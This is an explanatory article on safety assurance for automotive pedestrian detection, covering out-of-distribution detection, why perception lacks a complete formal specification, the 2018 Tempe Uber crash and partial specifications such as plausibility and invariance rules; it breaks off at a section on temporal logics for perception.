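# Out-of-distribution detection for automotive perception: why object perception has no complete formal specification, and what verification can offer instead

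## How a car recognises objects, and what specifying and verifying it would mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods flag inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning system learned from. In cars, engineers apply them to perception, the software that turns camera, radar or lidar data into a description of the objects around the vehicle. Modern perception relies on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This makes safety harder to show, because engineers ordinarily check a car component against a statement of what it must do, and nobody has written such a statement for "recognise every pedestrian" that covers every image a camera can deliver. OOD detection is one of several partial substitutes.

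### From a camera frame to the brakes

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a car, sensors record the surroundings, perception software turns the recordings into objects, planning software predicts how those objects will move and picks a path, and low-level controllers steer and brake. As Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *All You Need for Object Detection*, the sensors complement one another because cameras give detailed images, lidar measures depth in three dimensions, and radar keeps working in rain, fog and poor light. The perception software usually passes the planning software a list with one entry for each road user or other movable thing near the car. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021),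 in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call this list the world model.

SMIRK, a research prototype of pedestrian emergency braking, is small enough to follow from end to end. It runs in a simulator, its code is public, and Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). In an early version of the design, set out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), SMIRK sends a camera image to its neural network only when the radar signal implies a collision in less than four seconds. If the network reports a pedestrian, SMIRK brakes.

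The network is a YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detector, a common design that processes each image in a single pass. Its first part, the backbone, extracts visual features from the pixels. The neck combines those features at several scales, so that the network can find both nearby pedestrians, who appear large, and distant ones, who appear small. The head lays a grid over the image, and each cell proposes boxes around possible objects, with a confidence score for each box and a probability for each class of object. Several cells often propose a box for the same person, so a last step discards boxes that largely duplicate another. The output might be a single box with four coordinates, the class "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.87. The braking logic uses only this output, not the image. Some other detectors produce the same kind of output by first picking out promising regions and then classifying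 them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes newer detectors, built on the transformer architecture, that predict the whole set of objects at once and don't need to remove duplicates.

Commercial systems do not always keep perception and planning this far apart. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A decoder turns both into trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories before the car follows them. Tesla has gone further. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the company scrapped its old code for an end-to-end architecture, in which one network handles everything from sensor data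 to driving. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, an explicit object list helps with testing because a tester can compare it with what is on the street.

### Missed objects, ghost objects and overlap

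Hoss and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that the comparison can reveal. The world model may contain a road user but give the wrong speed or position. It may give the wrong class, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. Or it may be wrong about whether an object exists. A true positive is a real object that appears in the list, a false negative is a real object that the perception function misses, and a false positive, or ghost, is a listed object that does not exist. In emergency braking, if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, a human driver may still brake, but if it brakes for a ghost, the car behind may hit the braking car.

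Counting these errors requires a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This is a true positive at a common threshold of 0.5, which *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses. If the predicted box were another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU would fall to 2,000 / 6,000, about 0.33, and the output would count as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a ghost detection.

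The threshold is a convention among benchmark builders. It wasn't derived from braking distances, and a box with an IoU of 0.33 could well be good enough to stop for. The standard summary figures also don't reflect how dangerous an error is. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, drops by the same amount whether the pedestrian it misses is stepping off the kerb or standing far away behind a fence.

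### What a verifier needs

Formal verification uses algorithms to try to prove that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, *S*; a model of its environment, *E*; and a property that the system should have, *Φ*. The procedure outputs yes if *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If it outputs no, it typically also produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which *Φ* fails.

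Take the emergency brake. *S* is the car with its detector and brake controller, and *E* is the road with everyone on it. For *Φ*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time:

G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]

The G means "at all times". Whenever the automated vehicle (AV) is moving, its distance from any object in the environment must exceed a fixed safe margin Δ. This is a precise requirement on the whole car, but it does not refer to pedestrians or pixels, so it does not specify what the car's neural network should output for a given image.

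Some programs can be specified completely, and sorting is the textbook example. In *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of *Verified Functional Algorithms*, the specification of a sorting program *f* requires that, for every list, the output of *f* be in order and be a rearrangement of the input. Both clauses are needed, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second. Together they allow exactly one correct output for every list of numbers, so the specification is complete. It also permits a proof that covers all lists at once, which Appel notes in *Verified Functional Algorithms* that testing cannot do unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but there are far too many to test them all. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰ possible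 versions, or about 10²⁴¹.

A specification for a pedestrian detector could take the same form: "For every image, the output contains one box around each pedestrian and no other boxes." But when sorting numbers, "in order" can be defined by comparisons between neighbouring numbers, which a computer can carry out, whereas "pedestrian" has no such definition in terms of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask what the specification is for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Whether or not one can be written, developers currently rely on a labelled data set of images on which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand. It specifies the correct output only for those images.

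Even a complete specification could be wrong. The sorting chapter warns that one can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. To gain some confidence that it is, the chapter defines "sorted" in two different ways and sets out to prove the definitions equivalent. Engineers call checking that a component meets its stated specification verification. Validation is checking that the finished system is safe and fit for its real use, including whether the specification was right. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual mnemonic that verification checks whether "we are building the system right", and validation whether it is the right system. If a specification requires the car to stop within 30 metres of a brake command, for example, measuring the stopping distance is verification, while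 finding out that 30 metres is too long on the streets where people will drive the car is validation.

### The V-model and integrity levels

Car makers build this division into their development process, which they draw as a letter V. Engineers work down the left side, breaking the vehicle's requirements into requirements for subsystems and then for single components. They build the components at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing each component, then the subsystems, then the whole vehicle. Each level on the left specifies the level below it and sets the criteria for the tests opposite. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman, 2016) describes the process as tying each type of testing to a corresponding design or requirement document.

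For an emergency brake, the top-level requirement might be that the car avoids hitting pedestrians below a certain speed. One level down, perception must report a pedestrian early enough for the brakes to work. The neural network is further down, and at that level the specification side of the V-model has no complete requirements document for the verification side to test against. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to how such components are developed. A learned component imitates input-output behaviour found in data, without anyone extracting and modelling the relationships explicitly. The paper concludes that the classical V-model suits these systems only to a limited extent, and proposes a version that developers run through repeatedly.

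How thoroughly engineers must work at each level depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers list the hazards a failure could cause and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver or others could still prevent it. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Hazards rated below A need no special safety requirements. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), the ASIL sets how rigorous analysis, design and verification must be.

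According to its scope statement, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and does not address nominal performance. This leaves a gap for perception, because a detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware is flawless and it runs exactly as its developers trained it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such cases.

### When the world stops matching the training data

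Statisticians describe the source of the labelled images that stand in for a specification as a probability distribution. This training distribution, p(x, y), describes how likely the process that produced the training data is to yield an input *x*, such as an image, with the correct label *y*. Nobody knows the distribution explicitly. Developers have only a sample from it, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) stress in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, so every estimate of how well a network will generalise is an approximation.

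The joint distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up and p(y|x) describes which label is correct for it. Hodge and colleagues use these factors to define the ways the world can drift from the data. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Their example is a network trained on daytime images and then used at night, where the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian" but the pixels are darker and have less contrast. A blurred camera or heavier rain than the designers expected can also cause a covariate shift.

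A semantic shift affects the labels and can be either a label shift or a concept shift. In a label shift, the mix of classes p(y) changes while the members of each class look the same as before, or a new class appears. In a concept shift, the images stay the same but their correct labels change. Electric scooter riders are an example of a new class. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody foresaw them, that many detection data sets lack them, and that a detector would generally classify them as pedestrians. If developers had labelled scooter riders as pedestrians and regulators later decided that they count as vehicles, that would be a concept shift. The categories overlap in practice, since scooter riders also introduce new pixel patterns. The definitions also require that p(y|x), the correct label for every possible image, exists. This is the complete specification, which nobody can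 write down.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, so the network's test results may not hold for it. Accuracy usually falls substantially on such inputs, according to *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023). But a network can still label an unfamiliar image correctly, and some wrong labels are harmless. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, the network mistakes an unknown sign that orders drivers to stop for another sign that does the same, and the car stops.

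### Inside the design domain and still unfamiliar

The operational design domain (ODD), whose abbreviation is easily confused with OOD (out-of-distribution), is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated driving function to work, covering kinds of road, weather, time of day, speed and traffic. People describe it in ordinary engineering language, for instance "city streets, day and night, no snow, up to 50 km/h". The training distribution is over pixels and lidar points, and it depends on what the recording vehicles happened to encounter. The literature does not distinguish the two concepts consistently. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* treats "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" as interchangeable, while *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes inputs in the ODD from inputs in distribution.

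Hodge and colleagues show why the separation is worth keeping by describing three nested regions. The outermost, *W*, is everything the system could encounter. Inside it lies *C*, the ODD, where the developers must assure safety. Inside *C* lies *M*, the part of the ODD that the network has learned, which has holes labelled *B*. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign falls outside *C*, so the developers never promised that the car could handle it. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images falls inside *C* but outside *M*, because the network has not learned it. A sign in *B* was available in training, but the developers tuned the network for the best overall score, and it failed to learn that sign.

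Hodge and colleagues count the holes as OOD with respect to *M*, which is a broader use of the term than usual. An input in *B* may closely resemble training images, in which case a detector that measures only distance from the training data would not flag it. The nesting is also an idealisation, because a network trained partly on motorway footage may recognise cars on a motorway well even if its vehicle's ODD is limited to city streets. The edge of *C* is written down in a document, but nobody can draw the edge of *M* for a real network.

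For pedestrians, the dangerous region is the one between *M* and *C*. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues observe that data sets rarely capture pedestrians crossing in low light, because recording vehicles seldom encounter critical events. Suppose a car's ODD includes city streets at night, and a person in dark clothes crosses between two street lamps. The road type, hour, weather and speed are all within the designers' limits, so a monitor that checks only those conditions would not raise an alarm, even though the image may be unlike nearly everything in the training data.

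## Why pedestrian detection has no complete formal specification

The argument that nobody can specify a pedestrian detector as completely as a sorting program starts from how car makers refine requirements down the V-model. Refinement works only if something connects the terms in the top-level requirements, such as "pedestrian", to the quantities at the lowest level, such as pixels or radar reflections. Physics provides that connection for brakes and stability control, but for object recognition developers have only labelled examples. Checks at the lower levels therefore cannot show that the detector meets the top-level requirement.

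Most of this is uncontroversial. Developers currently have only examples, and the dispute is over whether they could ever have more.

### From a safety goal to a sensor signal

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues published the argument in 2012 in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, shortly after the first edition of the standard came out. They worked for the parts supplier Bosch and the certification company TÜV SÜD, and wrote about driver assistance in general, with neural networks as one example. They use the term "deductive model" for the knowledge engineers use to get from one level of description to the next. For example, an airbag must open in an accident, but its controller has no sensor for accidents, so engineers define an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. That definition is a deductive model, and everything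 further down the V-model depends on it.

A complete deductive model gives every input, output and function on one level a counterpart on the next. Antilock brakes and stability control come close, because physical models describe the car's motion well enough for engineers to derive a complete technical specification from them. The airbag's model also covers every case, since any acceleration is either above the threshold or not, but it is oversimplified, meaning it groups situations it should separate. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a pothole produced the same acceleration as an accident and the airbag opened, which led to an accident. The controller had followed its specification. Engineers accept such models because accidents and harmless jolts usually overlap only in a narrow range of accelerations. They also write the rule before building the airbag, so they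 can estimate in advance where it will fail.

When sensors leave a situation ambiguous, engineers sometimes add indicators that make one interpretation more likely but not certain. Spanfelner and colleagues call such models probabilistic. ISO 26262 was little help with them because it used probabilities only for hardware failures. The industry had accepted rates for those failures, but not for how often software misinterprets a scene.

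Object recognition relies on underspecified models. Engineers assume that every object has a correct class, but they cannot list all objects, so they collect samples, choose a general family of functions and adjust its parameters until the results fit. For example, a few points from a sine wave may lie close to a straight line. An engineer who fits a line to them gets a good match there, but the line does not follow the wave for long. A modern neural network is flexible enough to fit either shape, but many different curves pass through the same points, and the samples alone don't determine which of them is right elsewhere.

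### What tests show when examples replace requirements

An engineer can trace an airbag's safety goal through the acceleration threshold to the code. This isn't possible for a learned pedestrian detector, because the safety goal and system requirements concern pedestrians, while the software requirements below them describe a general-purpose learning program that could equally well learn to read handwriting. The program becomes a pedestrian detector only when training sets its parameters, after the developers have built most of the software and made the main design decisions.

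Module tests check the software against those requirements, so they can show only that the general-purpose program works as described, with layers that compute what they should and a learning algorithm that follows its definition. As Spanfelner and colleagues put it, testing each untrained neuron demonstrates that neurons behave like neurons. Passing these tests does not support any conclusion about the safety goal.

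Comparing the trained network with its training data does little to verify it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that training is no substitute for verification, because the trained model is "correct by construction" on the training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Images the developers held back from training are better evidence, but even thousands of hours of recorded driving contain a very small part of what can happen on a road.

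Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated what share of the software methods in ISO 26262 remains usable when a component lacks a specification or cannot be interpreted, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a component has no specification but people can understand its code, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret its inner workings, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, a combination they did not score. Having both cannot leave more methods usable than having either one alone, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain.

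### Categories that people learn from examples

Salay and colleagues give a reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete definition of "pedestrian". A car moves around in a human world, so it must recognise human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that examples are also needed. A child, for instance, learns what a dog is largely by being shown dogs. If the same holds for "pedestrian", learning from examples is more than a convenience for developers. Salay and colleagues conclude that machine learning may be necessary for such functions, and they recommend that the standard require partial specifications for them instead of complete ones.

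Seshia and colleagues reach a similar view from the field of formal verification. They consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception, although the requirement on the whole car, such as keeping a safe distance, can be stated precisely.

Salay and colleagues write that perception "may be inherently unspecifiable". *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), drops the "may" and calls "pedestrian" "an inherently unspecifiable concept", but offers no proof. One way to judge how much confidence that claim deserves is to try to define "pedestrian".

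### Writing a definition and breaking it

A specification of "pedestrian" could start from the instructions that data set builders give their annotators. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar data set for driving research, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot, including people who are walking or running. Taken literally, this definition excludes a wheelchair user, a man waiting at the kerb and a child who has crouched to pick up a ball. Annotators can still work with it because they fill in what it leaves out.

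A repaired version might read: "A pedestrian is any person on or near the road who is not in or on a vehicle." This now includes the waiting man, the crouching child and someone pushing a bicycle, who is beside a vehicle and not on it. It is still unclear whether a wheelchair user is included, because a wheelchair carries a person on wheels and some have motors. The definition could list the vehicles that count (cars, vans, lorries, buses, trams, motorcycles and bicycles), but this would make pedestrians of both wheelchair users and riders of electric scooters, who move quite differently from people on foot. Adding scooters to the list would exclude those riders, but also a four-year-old with one foot on a toy scooter. A motorcyclist who falls off and slides along the road becomes a pedestrian at some moment that the definition does not identify.

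Data set builders settle such cases by convention. In *nuScenes* (2020), a widely used driving benchmark, annotators labelled people in detail. The benchmark then maps adults, children, construction workers and police officers to the class "pedestrian", but maps wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices to "void", so a detector can miss every wheelchair user without lowering its pedestrian score. Counting wheelchairs would have little influence on the average, since the *data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes for them and 208,240 for adult pedestrians.

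Every version so far has relied on the word "person". Someone in a bear costume is a person, whereas a runner on a poster and a reflection in a shop window are not. The definition classifies all three correctly, but only for a reader who already knows what a person is. A computer needs something to measure, and Salay and Czarnecki try replacing the word with visible features: two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. They propose this condition as sufficient with high likelihood but not necessary, since it fails for a wheelchair user who is missing an arm and whose head is behind another object. It also fails for the person in the bear costume if the costume hides their arms. The runner on the poster has all the required parts, so the condition isn't strictly sufficient either.

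Context can help distinguish pedestrians from things that look like them. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, because the figure may be a mannequin. This rule also excludes many reflections, but it wrongly excludes a customer stepping out through a glass door. Using lidar to check that the figure has some depth would exclude posters. However, a mannequin left on the pavement would pass this test, and a woman behind a parked van might fail it if the lidar picks up only a few points on one shoulder.

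More rules would handle these cases but presumably run into others. Definitions in words hold up fairly well, while those a computer could check fail almost at once. This suggests that a complete formal specification may not exist, but a few failed attempts using one approach do not show that every approach fails.

### From words to pixels

Suppose that a committee settles all the borderline cases by decree, so that the definition in words is complete. Engineers still have to turn it into a predicate over pixels, a formula that is true or false of any given image and that a computer can evaluate. Salay and Czarnecki write out their condition in first-order logic, slightly shortened here:

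Ped(I) ≡ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I : Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, image I shows a pedestrian if it contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, with the limbs and torso connected. Although the notation is precise, a computer still cannot evaluate the formula, because it defines a pedestrian using four concepts (leg, torso, arm and head) that nobody has defined in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

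Defining a leg is no easier than defining a pedestrian, and at a distance it may be harder. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is 34 pixels high, and a leg 15 centimetres wide is about three pixels wide. In an isolated patch of that size, a leg, a bollard and the edge of a shadow can look alike. People use the surroundings, including the rest of the person, to tell them apart, so the definition of a leg would have to refer to the pedestrian it was meant to help define.

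Salay and Czarnecki see a partial solution in specification languages that suit images better than logic does. One example is the deformable part model, an older detection method that represents a body as a set of parts in a flexible arrangement. People can inspect such a model, and a computer can check an image against it. But developers train it partly on examples, starting from a seed model, so the specification still depends on examples to connect its terms to images.

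They also contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which they regard as not completely specifiable, with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which they think engineers could specify precisely and program by hand. "Obstacle" is closer to what sensors physically measure, but someone still has to specify which solid objects matter. For example, Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-only emergency brake that could mistake drink cans or gully covers for cars because the radar does not capture an object's height.

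Developers test emergency brakes with dummy cars, which look like ordinary cars to the sensor but do no damage in a collision. If a dummy and a real car produce identical sensor data, no function of those data can classify both correctly. The same is true of a pedestrian and a good enough photograph of one if the only sensor is a single camera. More sensors and longer recordings reduce the number of such pairs, but nobody can guarantee that they eliminate all of them. A specification that requires a detector to be right about the street for every possible input may therefore be impossible for any software to meet. This does not rule out a weaker specification, such as one that requires the detector to report a pedestrian whenever the data are compatible with one. Engineers would then need a predicate for "compatible with a pedestrian", which nobody has written either.

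### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that pedestrian detection cannot be specified may mean any of the following:

1. Nobody has written a complete specification.
2. The concept "pedestrian" has no necessary and sufficient conditions.
3. No predicate over sensor data picks out pedestrians independently of labelled examples or a trained detector.
4. The set of situations that a car can meet is open-ended.

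Nobody has written a complete formal specification of pedestrian detection. This claim is as well established as a negative of this kind can be, though a single published specification would refute it. Researchers in safety engineering and formal verification have reported the gap since 2012, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins still found it in 2025. Companies also still pay people to draw boxes on images, which would make little sense if they had a formula for identifying pedestrians.

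Evidence on how people categorise and the failed definitions above support the conjecture that human concepts lack necessary and sufficient conditions. This matters less than it first appears, because authorities can impose conditions where ordinary usage has none. For example, the everyday concept of an adult has no sharp boundary, but legislators set one at an age such as 18. A regulator could do the same for pedestrians and list every device that does or does not count. Engineers would still be unable to use that verbal definition to identify people from pixels.

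The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no independent predicate over sensor data exists, which is also a conjecture. The claim would be false without the word "independent". A camera can produce only finitely many different images, so if each has a correct answer, a table of all images and their answers exists mathematically, although it would be far too large to write down. Engineers lack a predicate that is short enough to write down and that people have reason to trust without already trusting a detector. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that no such predicate exists. A proof would have to show that every formula up to some length gives a wrong answer on at least one image, which would require a formal account of which answers are right. That account would itself be a specification, unless it was too long or too indirect to use as one.

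New things keep appearing in traffic, as electric scooters did, but this alone does not prevent a formal specification. Two short clauses specify sorting for infinitely many lists of numbers. New situations are a problem for definitions that consist of cases, such as a list of vehicles or a set of training images. A general predicate would cover new situations too, so they are a problem mainly because no such predicate is available.

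None of the four claims is an impossibility theorem. Spanfelner and colleagues call the weaknesses of such systems "fundamental and not avoidable", whatever future sensors and computers can do. They support this engineering judgement with examples, and it may well be right. For someone who has to approve a car this year, the first claim is enough, since nobody can check a detector against a specification that does not exist. The stronger claims matter to someone deciding whether to wait for a specification or fund research into one.

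### Human judgement as the specification

One objection is that people already have the specification in their heads. A competent adult can point out the pedestrians in almost any street scene. On this view, the correct output for an image is whatever such a person would say, which covers every image, including those nobody has taken yet.

Human judgement has authority over any formal definition of a pedestrian. If a definition contradicted nearly everyone's judgement of a clear photograph, engineers would correct the definition. But to prove a detector correct, an engineer would have to show that its output matches the human answer for every possible image, and that requires a description of the human answer that a computer can reason with. People supply only the answers themselves, one image at a time, which makes them what computer scientists call an oracle. Engineers can sample the oracle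 to make statistical estimates, but the samples do not prove a statement about all images.

The oracle is also inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. Web pages fall into vaguer categories than people on a street do, so the result is weak evidence of how often annotators would disagree about someone walking past in daylight. They probably almost always agree. Disagreement is more likely over small, dark or half-hidden figures, where a detector also has most difficulty. In the same line of work, a structured labelling tool made annotators more consistent. Stricter instructions may also help, but they would add rules like the vehicle list above, so the specification would no longer be simply what people would say.

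A specification must also define whether a detector should report the people visible in the image or the people who were on the street. In a night-time photograph, a person in dark clothes may be invisible to everyone who looks at it. A detector that reports nothing is correct by the first standard, but by the second it has missed a pedestrian. A safety engineer cares about who was on the street, and people looking at the photograph can be wrong about that.

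### A labelling program as the specification

Another reply is that a computer program is itself a formal object. Suppose a company has a very large network that labels images as well as people do but is too slow to run in a car. The company could define the correct output for any image as whatever this network produces. That specification would be mathematically precise and cover every image, and a computer could check any answer against it.

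This is a good reason not to say that a complete formal specification is impossible, but a specification defined by the large network would have limited value as a standard of correctness. A proof that the onboard detector agrees with the large network would not show that the large network is right. To show that, developers would need another specification or human labels on a sample of images, just as they did for the onboard detector. If they trained both networks on similar data, both may also miss the same wheelchair users, and the proof would still hold.

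Sorting does not have this circularity, because its specification is much simpler than most sorting programs, and a reader can see that the specification is right without running any of them. Reference programs are still an easy way to find errors, since developers can compare a small detector with a stronger one and inspect the images on which they disagree. Engineers could accept a reference program as their specification if they had strong independent evidence for it, but the safety argument would then depend on that evidence, most of which would be statistical.

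### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

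| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
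| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Two design choices made the changing labels dangerous. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It also predicted paths partly from a goal assigned to each type of object. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally got the goal of following it, while unknown objects got no goal and were treated as static. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, though the software could extrapolate from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

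The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

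Shahbeigi and Hawkins present the crash as a notable example of harm from missing or misunderstood safety requirements. The NTSB, however, determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

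The missing requirement was also easy to write. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing between junctions. After the crash, Uber changed its software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Both changes can be specified precisely without defining a pedestrian in pixels. The crash is therefore evidence that developers leave out requirements they could have written, but only weak evidence for the stronger claim that some requirements are impossible to write.

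The unstable labels are more relevant to the specification problem, since a person pushing a bicycle is a difficult case for any definition of a pedestrian. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software also contained other changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from the two new rules.

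## Requirements on perception that can be written down

Both rules that Uber added after the Tempe crash are partial specifications, which constrain some inputs or outputs and leave the rest unspecified. Salay and colleagues had recommended such specifications the year before the crash. Researchers have since written many for perception. Most constrain what a detector may report about the people it has found, and only a few concern whether it finds them.

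Seshia and colleagues grouped the properties that people try to specify for neural networks, including relations between input and output, invariance, monotonicity and behaviour over time. They count the assumption that inputs come from the training distribution as a property too. They distinguish properties that a single run of the network can violate from hyperproperties, which require comparing two or more runs.

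### Limits on a reported pedestrian

The plainest requirements have the form ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)). Whenever the input *x* meets condition *P*, the network's output f(x) must meet condition *Q*. Plausibility limits fit this pattern. One such limit is that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.74 metres) tall. A camera measures height in pixels, so the rule also needs the distance *d* to the object, from radar or lidar, and the camera's focal length *F* in pixels. For every box *b* with pixel height *h*:

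class(b) = pedestrian ⇒ h(b) · d(b) / F < 2.74 m

One requirement is that every box labelled as a pedestrian must correspond to a plausible human height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 200 pixels high at 20 metres corresponds to a figure four metres tall, so the detector may have found someone on a billboard. The car can check this while driving with very little computation, but a life-size poster passes, and so does a bollard mistaken for a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian never violates the rule, because it applies only to boxes that exist, so a detector that reports nothing satisfies it on every image.

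It is also unclear what the car should do about a violation. A violation is better evidence that something has gone wrong than that nobody is there, so deleting the box could remove a real person from the object list. A street performer on stilts would disappear, and an ordinary pedestrian could too. Someone 1.8 metres tall and 20 metres away is 90 pixels high in the image. If the lidar measures the wall 35 metres away instead of the person, the formula gives a height of 3.15 metres.

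### Comparing two outputs

Semantic invariance concerns pairs of images. Developers group images into classes X₁, X₂ and so on, within which the answer should not change:

for all x, x′ in the same class Xᵢ: f(x) = f(x′)

In an example from Seshia and colleagues, a network that decides whether an image contains a car should give the same answer when the car is moved or resized. A detector also outputs a box, so if a developer shifts a pedestrian 50 pixels to the right, the detector should still find the pedestrian and the box should move by the same amount. This can be tested without labeling the images, but a detector that misses the pedestrian in both images passes. Someone also has to decide which pairs of images the requirement covers. A pedestrian is still recognizable when the image shrinks a little, but not at three pixels high.

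Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, built a language for requirements that compare several runs. One of their examples is that a network which recognises a blurred handwritten digit must also recognise the sharp original:

f(blur(x)) = label(x) ⇒ f(x) = label(x)

Their software translates such a rule into a test program, which generates pairs of inputs and collects the violations. An equivalent rule for driving would be that a detector which finds a pedestrian through a smeared windscreen must also find the same pedestrian through a clean one. This rule is weaker than invariance, since it permits the detector to fail on the smeared image, and it needs a correct label. It is also easier to defend, because it is hard to think of a good reason for a detector to do worse on the clearer picture. Again, a detector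 that misses the pedestrian in both images does not violate the rule.

### Consistency from frame to frame

Signal temporal logic was made for quantities such as speed and distance. A perception function outputs a list of objects that changes length between frames, so engineers needed other logics. *PerceMon* (2021) describes two steps in developing these. The first let formulas refer to all objects in a frame and their classes and confidence scores, and the second added the geometry of their bounding boxes.

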